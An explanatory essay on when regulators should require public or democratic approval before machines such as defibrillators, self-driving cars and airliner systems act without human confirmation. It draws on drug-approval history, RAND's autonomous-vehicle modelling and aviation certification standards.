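# Pre-approval of automated life-or-death decisions: when and why regulators might require public sign-off before full automation

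## Automated life-or-death responses and the meaning of pre-approval

Pre-approval of automated life-or-death decisions means requiring a public body's permission before a machine may act without human confirmation where lives depend on the result. The issue arises in medicine, aviation, road transport and weapons, where some machines respond to an emergency faster than a person can take it in. Regulators already license many of these machines, but sometimes they license a design, sometimes a particular use of it, and sometimes the removal of the person from the decision. The central dispute is whether removing the person requires the public's consent as well as a technical finding that the machine is safe.

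With an automated external defibrillator (AED), a person and a machine can share a life-or-death decision. When someone collapses in cardiac arrest, a bystander switches the device on and sticks two electrode pads to the patient's chest. The electrodes send the heart rhythm to a processor, which, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains to consumers, analyses it to determine whether the patient needs a shock. The FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*, a guide for buyers, divides the devices into semi-automated ones, which prompt the user to press a button to deliver the shock, and fully automated ones, which deliver it without the user.

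The button on a semi-automated defibrillator gives the bystander less control than it seems to, because software makes the medical judgement in both semi-automated and fully automated defibrillators. Someone using a semi-automated device can withhold a shock that it recommends but cannot give one that it has ruled out, and most bystanders could not read a heart rhythm anyway. The person still has to notice the collapse, place the pads and keep everyone clear of the patient. US regulations, in the text that FindLaw publishes, also call the semi-automated kind "shock advisory", which understates its role, since the device chooses the treatment and the user only confirms it.

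An automated safety-critical response is an action that a machine both selects and carries out, and that can directly save or end lives. A smoke alarm saves lives but does not qualify because it leaves the action to people, and a lift motor does not qualify because people choose where it goes. A fully automated AED fits the definition, while a semi-automated one is a borderline case because the machine selects the shock but a person releases it. Full automation means that no human has to confirm the action or stand ready to stop it.

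### Degrees of human involvement

Engineers have graded the ground between manual and automatic for almost fifty years. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents, traces the practice to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who drew up ten levels for controlling undersea equipment from a distance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, gives a version in plain words. For questions of permission the ten levels reduce to four:

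- The machine advises, by listing options, narrowing them down or recommending one.
- It acts after a person confirms.
- It acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time.
- It acts alone.

Four of the FAA's ten levels belong to that final group, and they differ only in whether the machine informs anyone afterwards. That difference matters a good deal to an investigator but not to the patient or the pedestrian.

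A single ladder of automation levels hides which kinds of work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four kinds: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. A semi-automated AED does nearly all of the first three and leaves a person to press the shock button. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and rejects the ladder because it implies that more automation always means less human control. He argues that good design can often provide plenty of both. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that a software agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. The same is true of defibrillators, since a device good enough to deliver shocks on its own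 can still be designed to require a button press. A regulator can therefore accept a machine at one degree of autonomy and refuse it at another.

### Why short reaction times favour machines that act alone

If the person does nothing, a machine that needs confirmation stays idle, while a machine subject to veto goes ahead. T is the time between the machine's detection of a danger and the last moment at which acting still helps, and H is the time a person needs to notice, understand and respond. When T is well above H, the person can control the outcome under either arrangement. When T is below H, the person can't respond in time, so requiring confirmation effectively switches the machine off and allowing a veto effectively makes it fully automatic. The designer can still nominally choose confirmation or veto, but in practice the choice is between no automation and full automation.

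A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how small T can be. *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) describes how an Uber test car travelling at 40 miles an hour killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's software determined that hard braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking to avoid erratic driving, and relied on a safety driver whom the system was not designed to alert. The driver had most likely been watching a video and braked only after the collision. At that speed a car covers about 23 metres in 1.3 seconds, and a hard stop on a dry road takes roughly 20. An immediate automatic response might have stopped the car or at least slowed it greatly, whereas a distracted person warned at the same instant would have used up most of the distance before touching the pedal.

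Shneiderman objects to the ladder of automation levels, but he accepts full automation for machines such as airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and defensive weapons, for which "there is no time for human intervention or control".

For a public defibrillator, delay matters on a scale of minutes. In *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024) found that each minute of delay was associated with a 6% lower probability of survival. Pressing a button adds little delay on that scale. When Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005) tested untrained students on a manikin in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, those using the semi-automated model were a few seconds faster than those using the fully automatic one. They argue for the automatic mode because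 it spares a frightened layperson the decision. Since speed is not the only reason to remove the human, a regulator should ask which reason the maker is relying on.

The FAA's standard advises designers to let automation only suggest an action when a task carries greater uncertainty and risk. That is sound when there is time to spare, but in an emergency that lasts a second it means doing without the automated response, and people die whenever the machine would have been right. Shneiderman instead proposes extensive testing before use and monitoring afterwards. Pre-approval gives that idea a legal form. People can at least examine in advance the rule the machine will use to choose an action when there is no time to confirm the action itself.

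### The forms of legal permission

The law grants permission in several ways, which place the burden of proof differently. In *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems*, Borson and Xu (2022) compare the main ones across aircraft, cars and medical devices.

In type approval, which aviation calls type certification, the maker proves to a regulator that a design meets written rules before it enters service. The approval then covers every unit built to that design. The FAA also certifies the manufacturing process and each aircraft. Some of its rules are narrow, such as one on the diameter of control cables. Others leave room for judgement, such as the requirement that makers of engine controls minimise software errors by a method the FAA approves. European authorities approve car models in a similar way. According to the Department for Transport's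 *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving would also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In June 2026 the department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

The FDA reviews medical devices before sale, and this premarket review is stricter for riskier devices. AEDs are in the strictest class, Class III, for which US federal regulations (eCFR) generally require full premarket approval. The maker must give the FDA enough scientific evidence to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. It must also get approval before changing the design, manufacturing or label. The maker has to show that the device works on patients, whereas type approval mostly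 requires an aircraft maker to show that a design conforms to a standard.

An operating permit shifts the burden from the maker to whoever wants to run the machine. European rules classify drone flights by weight and danger. Low-risk flights generally need no authorisation, but for riskier ones the operator must convince a national authority that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The permit is valid only within operating limits on place, conditions and tasks, known in road vehicle rules as the operational design domain.

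Under self-certification, a product goes on sale before the regulator checks it. An American carmaker, for example, declares that its cars meet the federal standards and can sell them without prior government approval.

A regulatory exemption, or "sandbox", lifts particular rules for one applicant, for a fixed period and usually in a fixed area, while the regulator monitors a trial. The applicant must show that it can contain the trial's dangers, but it need not prove the product safe, since the trial is meant to test that. Staged approval expands permission as evidence from use accumulates, and one way to do this is to widen an exemption as good results come in.

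Authorisation by statute means that the legislature itself creates the power to let machines act and sets the conditions. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle that passes a "self-driving test". *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission report behind the Act, proposed that the company putting the vehicle forward should carry the burden of proof.

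One might expect the strictest permission to go with the least human involvement. Five familiar systems show otherwise.

| System | Human involvement | Form of permission |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance system in an airliner | Usually advises; the pilot flies the manoeuvre | Type certification |
| Semi-automated defibrillator (US) | Acts after a bystander presses a button | Premarket review |
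| Drone on a programmed flight near people (EU) | Acts unless the remote pilot takes over | Operating permit |
| Airbag (US) | Acts alone | Self-certification |
| Self-driving car (Great Britain) | Acts alone | Type approval, then authorisation under a statute |

An airbag deploys without human input, yet it can go on sale on its manufacturer's own certification, while a defibrillator that waits for someone to press a button needs FDA approval first. Borson and Xu attribute this to regulators fitting automation into whatever system already governs the product, which makes the industry's history matter more than the degree of autonomy. They predicted that self-driving cars "will be regulated like cars". This has proved only partly true in Britain, where type approval remains but Parliament has added a second layer of regulation that ordinary cars do not face.

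### Approving a product, a use or a transfer

That second layer exists because approval can cover three different things. Approving a product means accepting that the device does what its maker claims. Approving a use means allowing the device to do this in a particular setting, under particular conditions. Approving a transfer means letting a machine make a decision that a person used to make, with some answer to who is responsible for it.

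A regulator can approve a transfer of control from a person to a machine without treating it as a separate matter. In the FDA's list of approved defibrillators, ZOLL's AED Plus and Fully Automatic AED Plus share one entry, with the same date (26 May 2017) and application number. The agency reviewed evidence on safety and effectiveness, and approved the removal of the shock button as a feature of the product.

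Under the British 2024 Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is controlling it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention", which is very nearly the definition of full automation given above. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), state that the purpose of authorisation is to change who bears legal responsibility for the vehicle's behaviour. As the Law Commissions had worked out, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for speeding or dangerous driving while the car drives itself, and a company answers to a regulator instead.

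### Technical findings and societal sign-off

Technical analysis can estimate how often a machine will fail, and how badly, and compare the result with a standard, but it cannot set the standard. When the Law Commissions asked how safe a self-driving car ought to be, everyone who replied wanted it to be safer than human drivers. They disagreed about how much safer. Some would accept a small improvement because it would save lives at once, while others thought the public would tolerate only a large one. Some also objected to a car that lowered total casualties while putting pedestrians or disabled people at greater risk. The commissions concluded that how much risk the public will accept "is a political question, best taken by ministers".

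Parliament kept part of that question for itself. Before ministers can authorise any vehicle, they must prepare a statement of safety principles and consult bodies that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety. Under section 2 of the Act, the statement takes effect if both Houses vote for it. The Department for Transport opened its draft to public comment in June 2026 and told readers they needed no technical expertise to respond. This is societal sign-off, meaning approval that rests on a public or democratic decision as well as a technical finding. Parliament votes only on the standard, and the transport secretary then judges each vehicle against it.

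Society arguably signed off on defibrillators too, since the FDA applies a test that Congress wrote. But Congress wrote it for medical devices in general. The test is whether a device is safe and effective for its intended use, and it has no obvious place for the question of whether a person ought to make the decision. How much that omission matters depends on whether handing a decision to a machine raises any issue besides risk. Chesterman thinks it sometimes does. He treats driverless cars mainly as a problem of managing risk, which better engineering and adjusted rules can largely solve. With autonomous weapons, he finds a moral objection to the delegation itself, which would remain even if the machine were proven to make fewer mistakes than a soldier. Almost nobody has that objection to an airbag, so a sound technical finding may be all the approval it needs. But no test result could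 settle whether to approve a weapon that picks its own human targets.

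## Reasons to require approval first, and the cost of waiting

Most arguments for pre-approval concern risk, so better risk controls could answer them. The exception is the argument that life-or-death decisions need public authority. The main argument against pre-approval also concerns risk, because people whom the system might have saved continue to die while a regulator reviews it.

### Bystanders who did not accept the risk

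The buyer of a self-driving car at least partly accepts its dangers, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of it does not. If nobody may expose others to a serious new danger without their consent, and no company could ask everyone who uses a road, then a body entitled to speak for those people must agree first. Societies already treat human drivers this way, since learners must pass a test before driving alone.

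The premise about consent is too strong, because pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either. If a machine lowers that risk for every pedestrian, insisting on their consent only prolongs the greater danger. The argument is stronger when nobody yet knows whether the risk will fall, or when it falls overall but rises for some people. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the engineer Philip Koopman imagines robotaxis whose well-off passengers never die but which triple the danger to pedestrians. Total deaths could still fall considerably. He therefore wants makers to show that no identifiable group of road users faces a substantially higher risk, and that the average risk is no worse than with human drivers. Defibrillators raise this problem far less, because the patient who bears most of the risk of a wrong shock is also the person the device is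 meant to save.

Unlike patients in a drug trial, the pedestrians around a self-driving test car haven't signed a consent form, which is a fair reason for a public body to decide where companies may test the cars. In *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes an author who finds it odd that road trials continue after deaths that would have halted a drug trial. That claim is mistaken about deaths, since patients die in many cancer trials and the usual question is whether those taking the new drug do worse than those without it. The comparison doesn't show that the cars are too dangerous.

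### Deaths that no payment can undo

The law often lets a firm sell first and pay for any harm later. This is enough only if the payment restores the victim or the prospect of paying makes the firm take care beforehand. Money can't restore the dead, and a firm can't pay more than it owns, so the prospect of paying only partly deters it from risking a very large disaster. On this argument, the state has to prevent such deaths instead of relying on payment afterward.

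Irreversibility alone gives no reason to wait, because deaths caused by delaying a better defibrillator are as irreversible as deaths caused by a faulty one. Limits on how much a company can be made to pay for harm are a stronger reason. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) reviews earlier economic models of the choice, including a 2011 model by Immordino and colleagues. In that model, free sale works best for low-risk products, rising fines for more dangerous ones, and strict authorisation where harm is likely and fines are capped.

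Automation can also be hard to reverse. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyse activities whose effects on others become clearer only after they begin, when they are costly to undo. Their main case is company mergers, but an emergency service that has let staff go because machines do the work would be in a similar position. A regulator who found a problem might leave the machine running because removing it would do more damage. An earlier review couldn't have uncovered facts that emerge only in use, which favours a small first release over either a long examination or a full launch.

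### One fault across a whole fleet

Copies of a program all react to the same situation in the same way, so one fault can cause repeated accidents, whereas human mistakes are mostly independent of each other. For example, one flight-control function brought down two Boeing 737 MAX airliners within five months. If a single fault can kill many people before anyone responds, and an inspection could catch it before release, the burden of inspecting looks small compared with the harm it could prevent.

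The shared fault doesn't by itself raise the expected number of deaths. Suppose a thousand drivers each have a 1% chance of killing someone this year. The expected toll is 10. If a thousand cars instead share a program with a 1% chance of a fault that makes every car kill one person, the expected toll is still 10, but there is a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of a thousand. Whether that is worse depends on how much more one fears a thousand deaths at once than the same number spread out. Software repairs can also spread as fast as faults, so one update can fix a whole fleet, whereas each generation of human drivers has to learn about the dangers of alcohol again.

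However, advance testing is more useful for shared software than for human drivers. Testing one copy of a program reveals something about every copy, as long as the program stays the same, while one driver's test reveals almost nothing about the next driver. Koopman points out that a car with a good record may no longer count as safe after one bad software update.

### Responsibility after an accident

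Chesterman asks who was responsible for the Uber crash in Tempe: Uber, the safety driver, the company behind the software, the car itself or nobody. Courts need someone to hold accountable so that they can punish wrongdoing and compensate victims. When a machine acts alone, the fault may lie in several companies' work, and each can blame another. On this argument, the state should settle who is responsible before the machine goes into use.

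Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, discuss robots and other AI systems that act physically, and give the example of a highly autonomous robot surgeon that removes a healthy organ. They recommend both clearer liability and mandatory testing and certification. A country could adopt either without the other. For example, a legislature can decide which company is liable for a machine without having the machine inspected. Uncertainty about blame therefore supports clearer liability rules, but it supports mandatory testing only if companies would still be too careless under those rules. Britain's 2024 Act combines liability and testing in a single authorisation.

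### Buyers who cannot judge the product

Bad products lose sales when buyers can recognise them. A school that buys a defibrillator can't test it on a dying patient, and may own it for years before anyone needs it. If buyers can't tell good products from bad, manufacturers gain little from making good ones, and someone with expertise has to judge for the buyers.

Senator Estes Kefauver made this case against American drug companies in hearings that began in 1959. He argued that companies were using exaggerated claims to sell dubious new drugs at high prices, and that doctors weren't sceptical enough, partly because they didn't pay for the drugs themselves. Kefauver concluded that having regulators check the claims would be cheaper than finding out whether they were true after people had used the drugs.

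In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman answered that buyers learned quickly. He looked at 16 drugs from 1960–62 that the American Medical Association judged ineffective or poor value for at least some uses, and found that their market share shrank by an average of about 13% a year. He also compared ordinary prescribers with hospitals, many of which had expert committees to choose their drugs. New drugs from that period at first made up 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories, against 14% elsewhere. Four years later the figures were about 12% and 14%, so the experts had come to share the ordinary doctors' view.

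Peltzman's reply works well for products that people use often and can compare, but poorly for a machine that matters only once in several years, or whose fatal errors are so rare that no single owner will see one. Buyers' ignorance is a more direct argument for independent testing than for a ban on untested products, because a government could publish test results and let people buy what they like. A ban would also protect bystanders.

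Requiring approval first may also give makers a reason to look for faults. Figueroa and colleagues show that if a regulator will allow a product whose harm is unknown, discovering the harm brings the firm only fines, so the firm does better not to investigate. A rule that withholds permission until there is evidence would change that incentive. Their model supports this only indirectly, because its regulator can act only once the product is on sale, but the prospect of a ban can still push a firm to do research.

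### Authority over life and death

Some people would require public approval even for a machine that never made a mistake. They argue that only someone answerable to the public may decide who is killed or left to die. Because a machine is answerable to nobody, they say, a public body must authorize giving it that decision.

One reply to the argument for public approval is that the company behind a machine can take responsibility for it, as a hospital does for its equipment. Another is that private individuals make life-or-death decisions every day. Surgeons and lorry drivers hold a licence, but the public doesn't approve each operation or overtaking manoeuvre. The argument for approval is strongest where a machine exercises power that belongs to the state, or selects people to die. Chesterman objects to autonomous weapons on moral grounds, and he also sees a loss of legitimacy when public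 officials hand their powers to an algorithm.

If a machine would cause fewer deaths than human decision-makers, refusing to use it means accepting extra deaths so that a person, or a process that people control, makes the decision. This is defensible, since societies accept drawbacks in other procedures they value, such as jury trials. But anyone who holds this view should be able to say roughly how many extra deaths they would accept, and someone who would accept none is objecting only to the risk that the machine decides badly.

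### The people who die during the wait

The main argument against pre-approval is that if a machine would save lives, people die during each year of review whom it would have saved, and those deaths matter as much as any that a bad machine would cause. Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a medical trial that doctors end early because the treatment is plainly working. The surgeon wrote that more than 39,000 Americans had died in road crashes in the previous year, and that there was "a public health imperative" to expand the use of driverless cars quickly.

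People who die because approval takes time cannot be identified. If someone dies of cardiac arrest while a better defibrillator awaits approval, the death certificate lists only the cardiac arrest, and nobody can tell whether the new device would have saved them. The harm from a wrong shock is easier to see, because there is a family, a device log and perhaps an inquiry.

Regulators therefore have a reason to fear a wrong approval more than a wrong delay. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whom outsiders judge after the results are known. In the model, this regulator limits or delays approval even when no new information is coming. Many agencies also care about consumers but give little weight to company profits, which Figueroa and colleagues identify as another source of excess caution. That bias should matter less for life-saving machines, because the lives saved count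 as a benefit to consumers.

The bias toward caution isn't uniform. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, observe that American agencies are often lenient once they are involved, and cite the FAA, which delegates much testing to manufacturers. During the covid-19 pandemic, the harm caused by delay was in the news every day, and regulators came under pressure to speed up. A regulator's caution seems to depend on which victims the public can see and how close the regulator is to the industry.

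Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, object to the argument from lives saved on different grounds. They write that promoters of self-driving cars present the technology as the only solution to road deaths, which draws attention away from other approaches. A government can build safer junctions or enforce speed limits while it examines the cars. The cost of waiting is therefore the number of lives the cars would save beyond those that such measures could save in the meantime.

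### What the history of drug approval shows

Drug regulation provides the longest record of the harm caused by waiting for approval. Before 1962, an American company had to satisfy the FDA that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. The Kefauver–Harris amendments of that year also required proof that the drug worked as claimed, and removed the time limit. Congress acted after thalidomide caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers had taken it in Europe while pregnant. Although some American doctors had received thalidomide for trials, the FDA had already kept it off the market under the old law. Congress tightened the rules anyway, which supports the view that visible victims drive policy.

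Peltzman found that new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before, fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate how much of this drop the 1962 amendments caused, he used data from 1948–62 to model the number of new drugs based on the size of the market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments.

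He then used what buyers had been willing to pay for earlier drugs to estimate that the missing ones would have been worth $300–400 million a year to patients. Under pessimistic assumptions about earlier drugs, the law kept people from wasting $100–150 million a year on poor ones, but he thought the true saving was less than half that. Overall, he estimated that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on all their prescriptions would have.

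His comparison with Britain strengthens the case that the law mattered. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but in 1966–71 it introduced only about half as many. Thalidomide had been on sale in Britain, so if it had simply made companies nervous, one would expect introductions to have fallen at least as much there.

Other parts of the study are weaker. The forecast rests on fifteen annual figures. Peltzman read the American Medical Association's evaluations as showing that 20% of the evaluated drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective or poor value, compared with about 10% of those from 1964–70. This suggests the law did filter out bad drugs. Peltzman set the result aside because there was roughly a 7% chance that it was luck, and because the waste had shrunk only in proportion to the benefits.

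Peltzman's study has two limits that matter for life-or-death machines. It measured the effect of a heavier burden of proof on an industry that already needed permission to sell, so it addresses how much evidence to demand and how long to spend reviewing it, but doesn't compare approval with no approval. Peltzman also left drug safety to a separate, longer study, and conceded that his method was "inadequate when applied to unusually harmful or beneficial drugs", which are the drugs most like a defibrillator or an automatic brake. He reported that the longer study made the net loss larger.

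According to a 1985 article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Development time had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade. Critics called the result the "drug lag". In a 2024–25 article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Hooper and Henderson blame the 1962 law for "six decades of lost lives". Peltzman's 1973 figures can't establish that, because he measured losses in money rather than lives. *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, examines two recent cases in which rules were eased. After a 2017 law lowered barriers to generic drugs, more makers entered the market and prices fell. The accelerated approval of covid-19 vaccines in 2020 brought net benefits that the paper calls unprecedented. Companies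 still tested those vaccines on tens of thousands of people before the FDA allowed public use, so the episode supports fast review much more strongly than it supports having no review.

### Kalra and Groves on self-driving cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. At the time, developers ran small test fleets with safety drivers on board. Kalra and Groves compared releasing cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not save lives in the long run under any conditions they tried, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. The policies resulted in similar numbers of deaths only if cars improved rapidly without wide use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

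*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures that RAND simulated. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in the United States in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They are 90% safer by 2035, cover 80% of all miles after 40 years, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, the law keeps the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, and they reach the same share of miles in 30 years, but they have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070.

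These figures depend on assumptions. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that the model does not predict the rates of adoption and improvement, which the user supplies. The imagined 2020 launch never happened. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a company developing autonomous vehicles and said that he had no influence on the work.

The largest assumption is that a car released early is safer than a human driver. If that is known, waiting can only increase deaths over time, unless the delay itself makes the cars much better. But a regulator facing a new car doesn't know whether it is safer. RAND acknowledged that no accepted method existed for telling whether a car had reached a given level of safety, and Kalra and Paddock had calculated in *Driving to Safety* that test driving alone could take decades to show it. *The Enemy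 of Good* thus estimates the harm from setting the safety threshold too high but leaves out the value of a test that separates safer cars from more dangerous ones.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggested that cars slightly worse than human drivers might eventually save more lives, if early use improved them quickly. The argument from consent is strongest against such a policy, because some people would die in the first years so that others could travel more safely later.

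Kalra herself did not recommend releasing driverless cars as soon as they had a small safety advantage. She said that a crash by a fairly safe car could provoke a backlash that halted the industry, and that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. If she is right, some of the time spent on approval saves lives by keeping the technology acceptable to the public. The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar point in *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process* (Rea), saying that the benefits won't arrive without "credible assurance" of safety for the public.

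### Testing first compared with deploying first

Suppose that people doing some task cause 1,000 deaths a year. A new system would cause 800 a year with probability 0.8, or 1,500 with probability 0.2. A one-year test would reliably show which rate is correct.

If the regulator tests the system first, people keep doing the task for a year, and the regulator then allows the system only if it is good. Over ten years, this saves an expected 0.8 × 200 × 9 = 1,440 lives. If the regulator allows the system immediately and withdraws a bad one after t years, a good system has the full ten years to save lives, for an expected 0.8 × 200 × 10 = 1,600. A bad one causes an expected 0.2 × 500 × t = 100t extra deaths. Deploying first therefore saves an expected 1,600 − 100t lives, which is better than testing first only if t is below 1.6 years.

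If the test lasts d years, testing first saves 1,600 − 160d, so deploying first saves more whenever t is less than 1.6d. The better choice depends on how long withdrawal takes relative to the test, and on the odds and the stakes, but not on the length of the ten-year period.

| Assumptions | Lives saved by testing first | Lives saved by deploying first | Deploying first is better if t is below |
|---|---|---|---|
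| One-year perfect test | 1,440 | 1,600 − 100t | 1.6 years |
| Two-year perfect test | 1,280 | 1,600 − 100t | 3.2 years |
| One-year test, wrong one time in ten | 1,296 − 10t | 1,600 − 100t | 3.4 years |
| One-year perfect test, even odds that the system is good | 900 | 1,000 − 250t | 0.4 years |
| One-year perfect test, human toll cut to 900 by other means | 720 | 800 − 120t | 0.7 years |

The imperfect test fails one good system in ten and passes one bad system in ten, and a bad system that passes stays in use for t years. Failing good systems leads to 144 expected deaths. Passing bad ones leads to 10t, or 20 if withdrawal takes two years. With these numbers, a regulator should worry more about rejecting good machines, as the FDA's critics say. If a system is equally likely to be good or bad, the case for testing is much stronger, because the bad system does more harm each year than the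 good one does good. The last row applies Bailey and Erickson's objection: if better roads and enforcement cut the human toll to 900 without changing the machine's, the good system saves fewer lives and the bad one causes more extra deaths.

Real regulators can also choose when to stop testing. In the model of Henry and colleagues, the best policy is to keep testing while the evidence is mixed, adopt the product once confidence passes an upper limit, and drop it if confidence falls below a lower one. Bad news after adoption can still lead to withdrawal. An unregulated firm in their model would launch immediately and never withdraw, so the value of deploying first depends on whether an authority can end the deployment. In the example, if nobody ever withdrew a bad system, the expected saving would fall to 600 lives. That is still better than never using the system, but it carries a one-in-five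 chance of 5,000 extra deaths.

The delay t covers noticing the fault, deciding that it is serious and getting the machine out of use. If the system did all the work, a bad one would cause about 125 deaths a month where people had caused 83, and the difference would soon be obvious. If it did 1% of the work, there would be 15 deaths a year instead of 10, which could easily be chance. But far fewer people would die in the meantime, which is one reason to expand in steps. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society learns about a technology's risks over time, it is best to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. London and his colleague David Danks proposed a sequence for cars that begins with simulation, moves to limited road use with trained human co-pilots and then eases restrictions as the cars meet their targets.

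Suppose the regulator in the example lets the new system do a tenth of the work for the first year, then either gives it all the work or withdraws it. A bad system would cause about 150 deaths that year and a good one about 80, a difference too large to be chance. This approach would save an expected 1,446 lives over ten years, only six more than a perfect test beforehand. A limited release is therefore mainly useful when no test can reproduce real conditions, and it still puts bystanders at risk before anyone knows whether the system is good.

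The case for strict testing before sale is stronger when faults are hard to find and fix afterward. A company that runs its own robotaxis can halt all of them on the day it learns of a fault. Defibrillators hang in schools and gyms whose owners may never see a recall notice, and many go unused for years, so a fault takes a long time to appear and longer to remove. On that ground, defibrillators need a more demanding test before sale than robotaxis do, even though robotaxis endanger more bystanders.

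## Aviation: how machines were allowed to take control

Aircraft already needed a government certificate when engineers began to automate airliners, so aviation regulators argued mostly about what a maker had to prove before a machine took over part of the flying, and rarely about whether approval should come first. Since the 1960s, they have allowed machines to land airliners in fog and pull fighter aircraft out of dives. They also allowed the Boeing 737 MAX into service with a flight-control function that led to 346 deaths.

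### How certification works

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way to certify the systems of large aircraft. The maker first lists the aircraft's functions, works out what would happen if each one failed or misbehaved, and sorts these failure conditions by severity. A minor one adds slightly to the crew's work, and a major one significantly reduces the margin of safety. A hazardous one may kill a few people, or overload the pilots so badly that they can't be relied on. A catastrophic one would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

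The worse the consequences of a failure, the rarer it must be and the more carefully the maker must develop any software involved. The levels of care for software come from DO-178C, an industry standard that American and European regulators accept.

| Severity of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
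| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s British officials reckoned that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that roughly a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

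10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Nobody had counted the hundred failure conditions. The officials also started from the accident rate of the time, which passengers had not agreed to. If 5,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year, one failure condition at the limit would occur about once in 67 years, but a hundred such conditions would cause three disasters every two years. The FAA keeps the limit because aircraft designed to meet it have proved acceptably safe in service, and doesn't treat it as a target for accidents.

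Apart from a few narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Designers therefore add backups and look for anything that could disable a part and its backup together, such as wiring that runs through the same space. A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. One accepted solution is to check it often enough that the chance of a hidden failure stays below one in a thousand. The main part is then allowed to fail about once in a million hours, because the chance of both failing is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

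Probabilities of this kind suit parts that wear out. A software mistake is present from the first day, and measuring such a rare failure directly would take billions of flight hours, more than any test programme could complete. DO-178C therefore covers how people write and check the program. At level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require a check by someone other than the author. Developers must link every requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it, and link every piece of code back to a requirement, so that the program contains nothing beyond what was required.

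*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) reported that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements, which the software standard DO-178C doesn't cover. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, likewise found that the standard relies on a separate safety assessment and on sound requirements from outside the software team. A program can therefore pass at the highest level and still do something dangerous that its designers specified.

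The analysis assigns no probability to pilot error, because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate how often crews will make mistakes. The manufacturer may assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure if they could recognise it and the response wouldn't overload them. If that assumption is wrong, the failure can be classified as less severe than it is, and the backups and software checks based on that classification will be too weak.

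### Automatic landing

In June 1965 a British Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight, at Heathrow in good visibility. The system followed a radio beam down towards the runway, raised the nose and put the wheels on the ground. The pilots watched and could disconnect it at any time.

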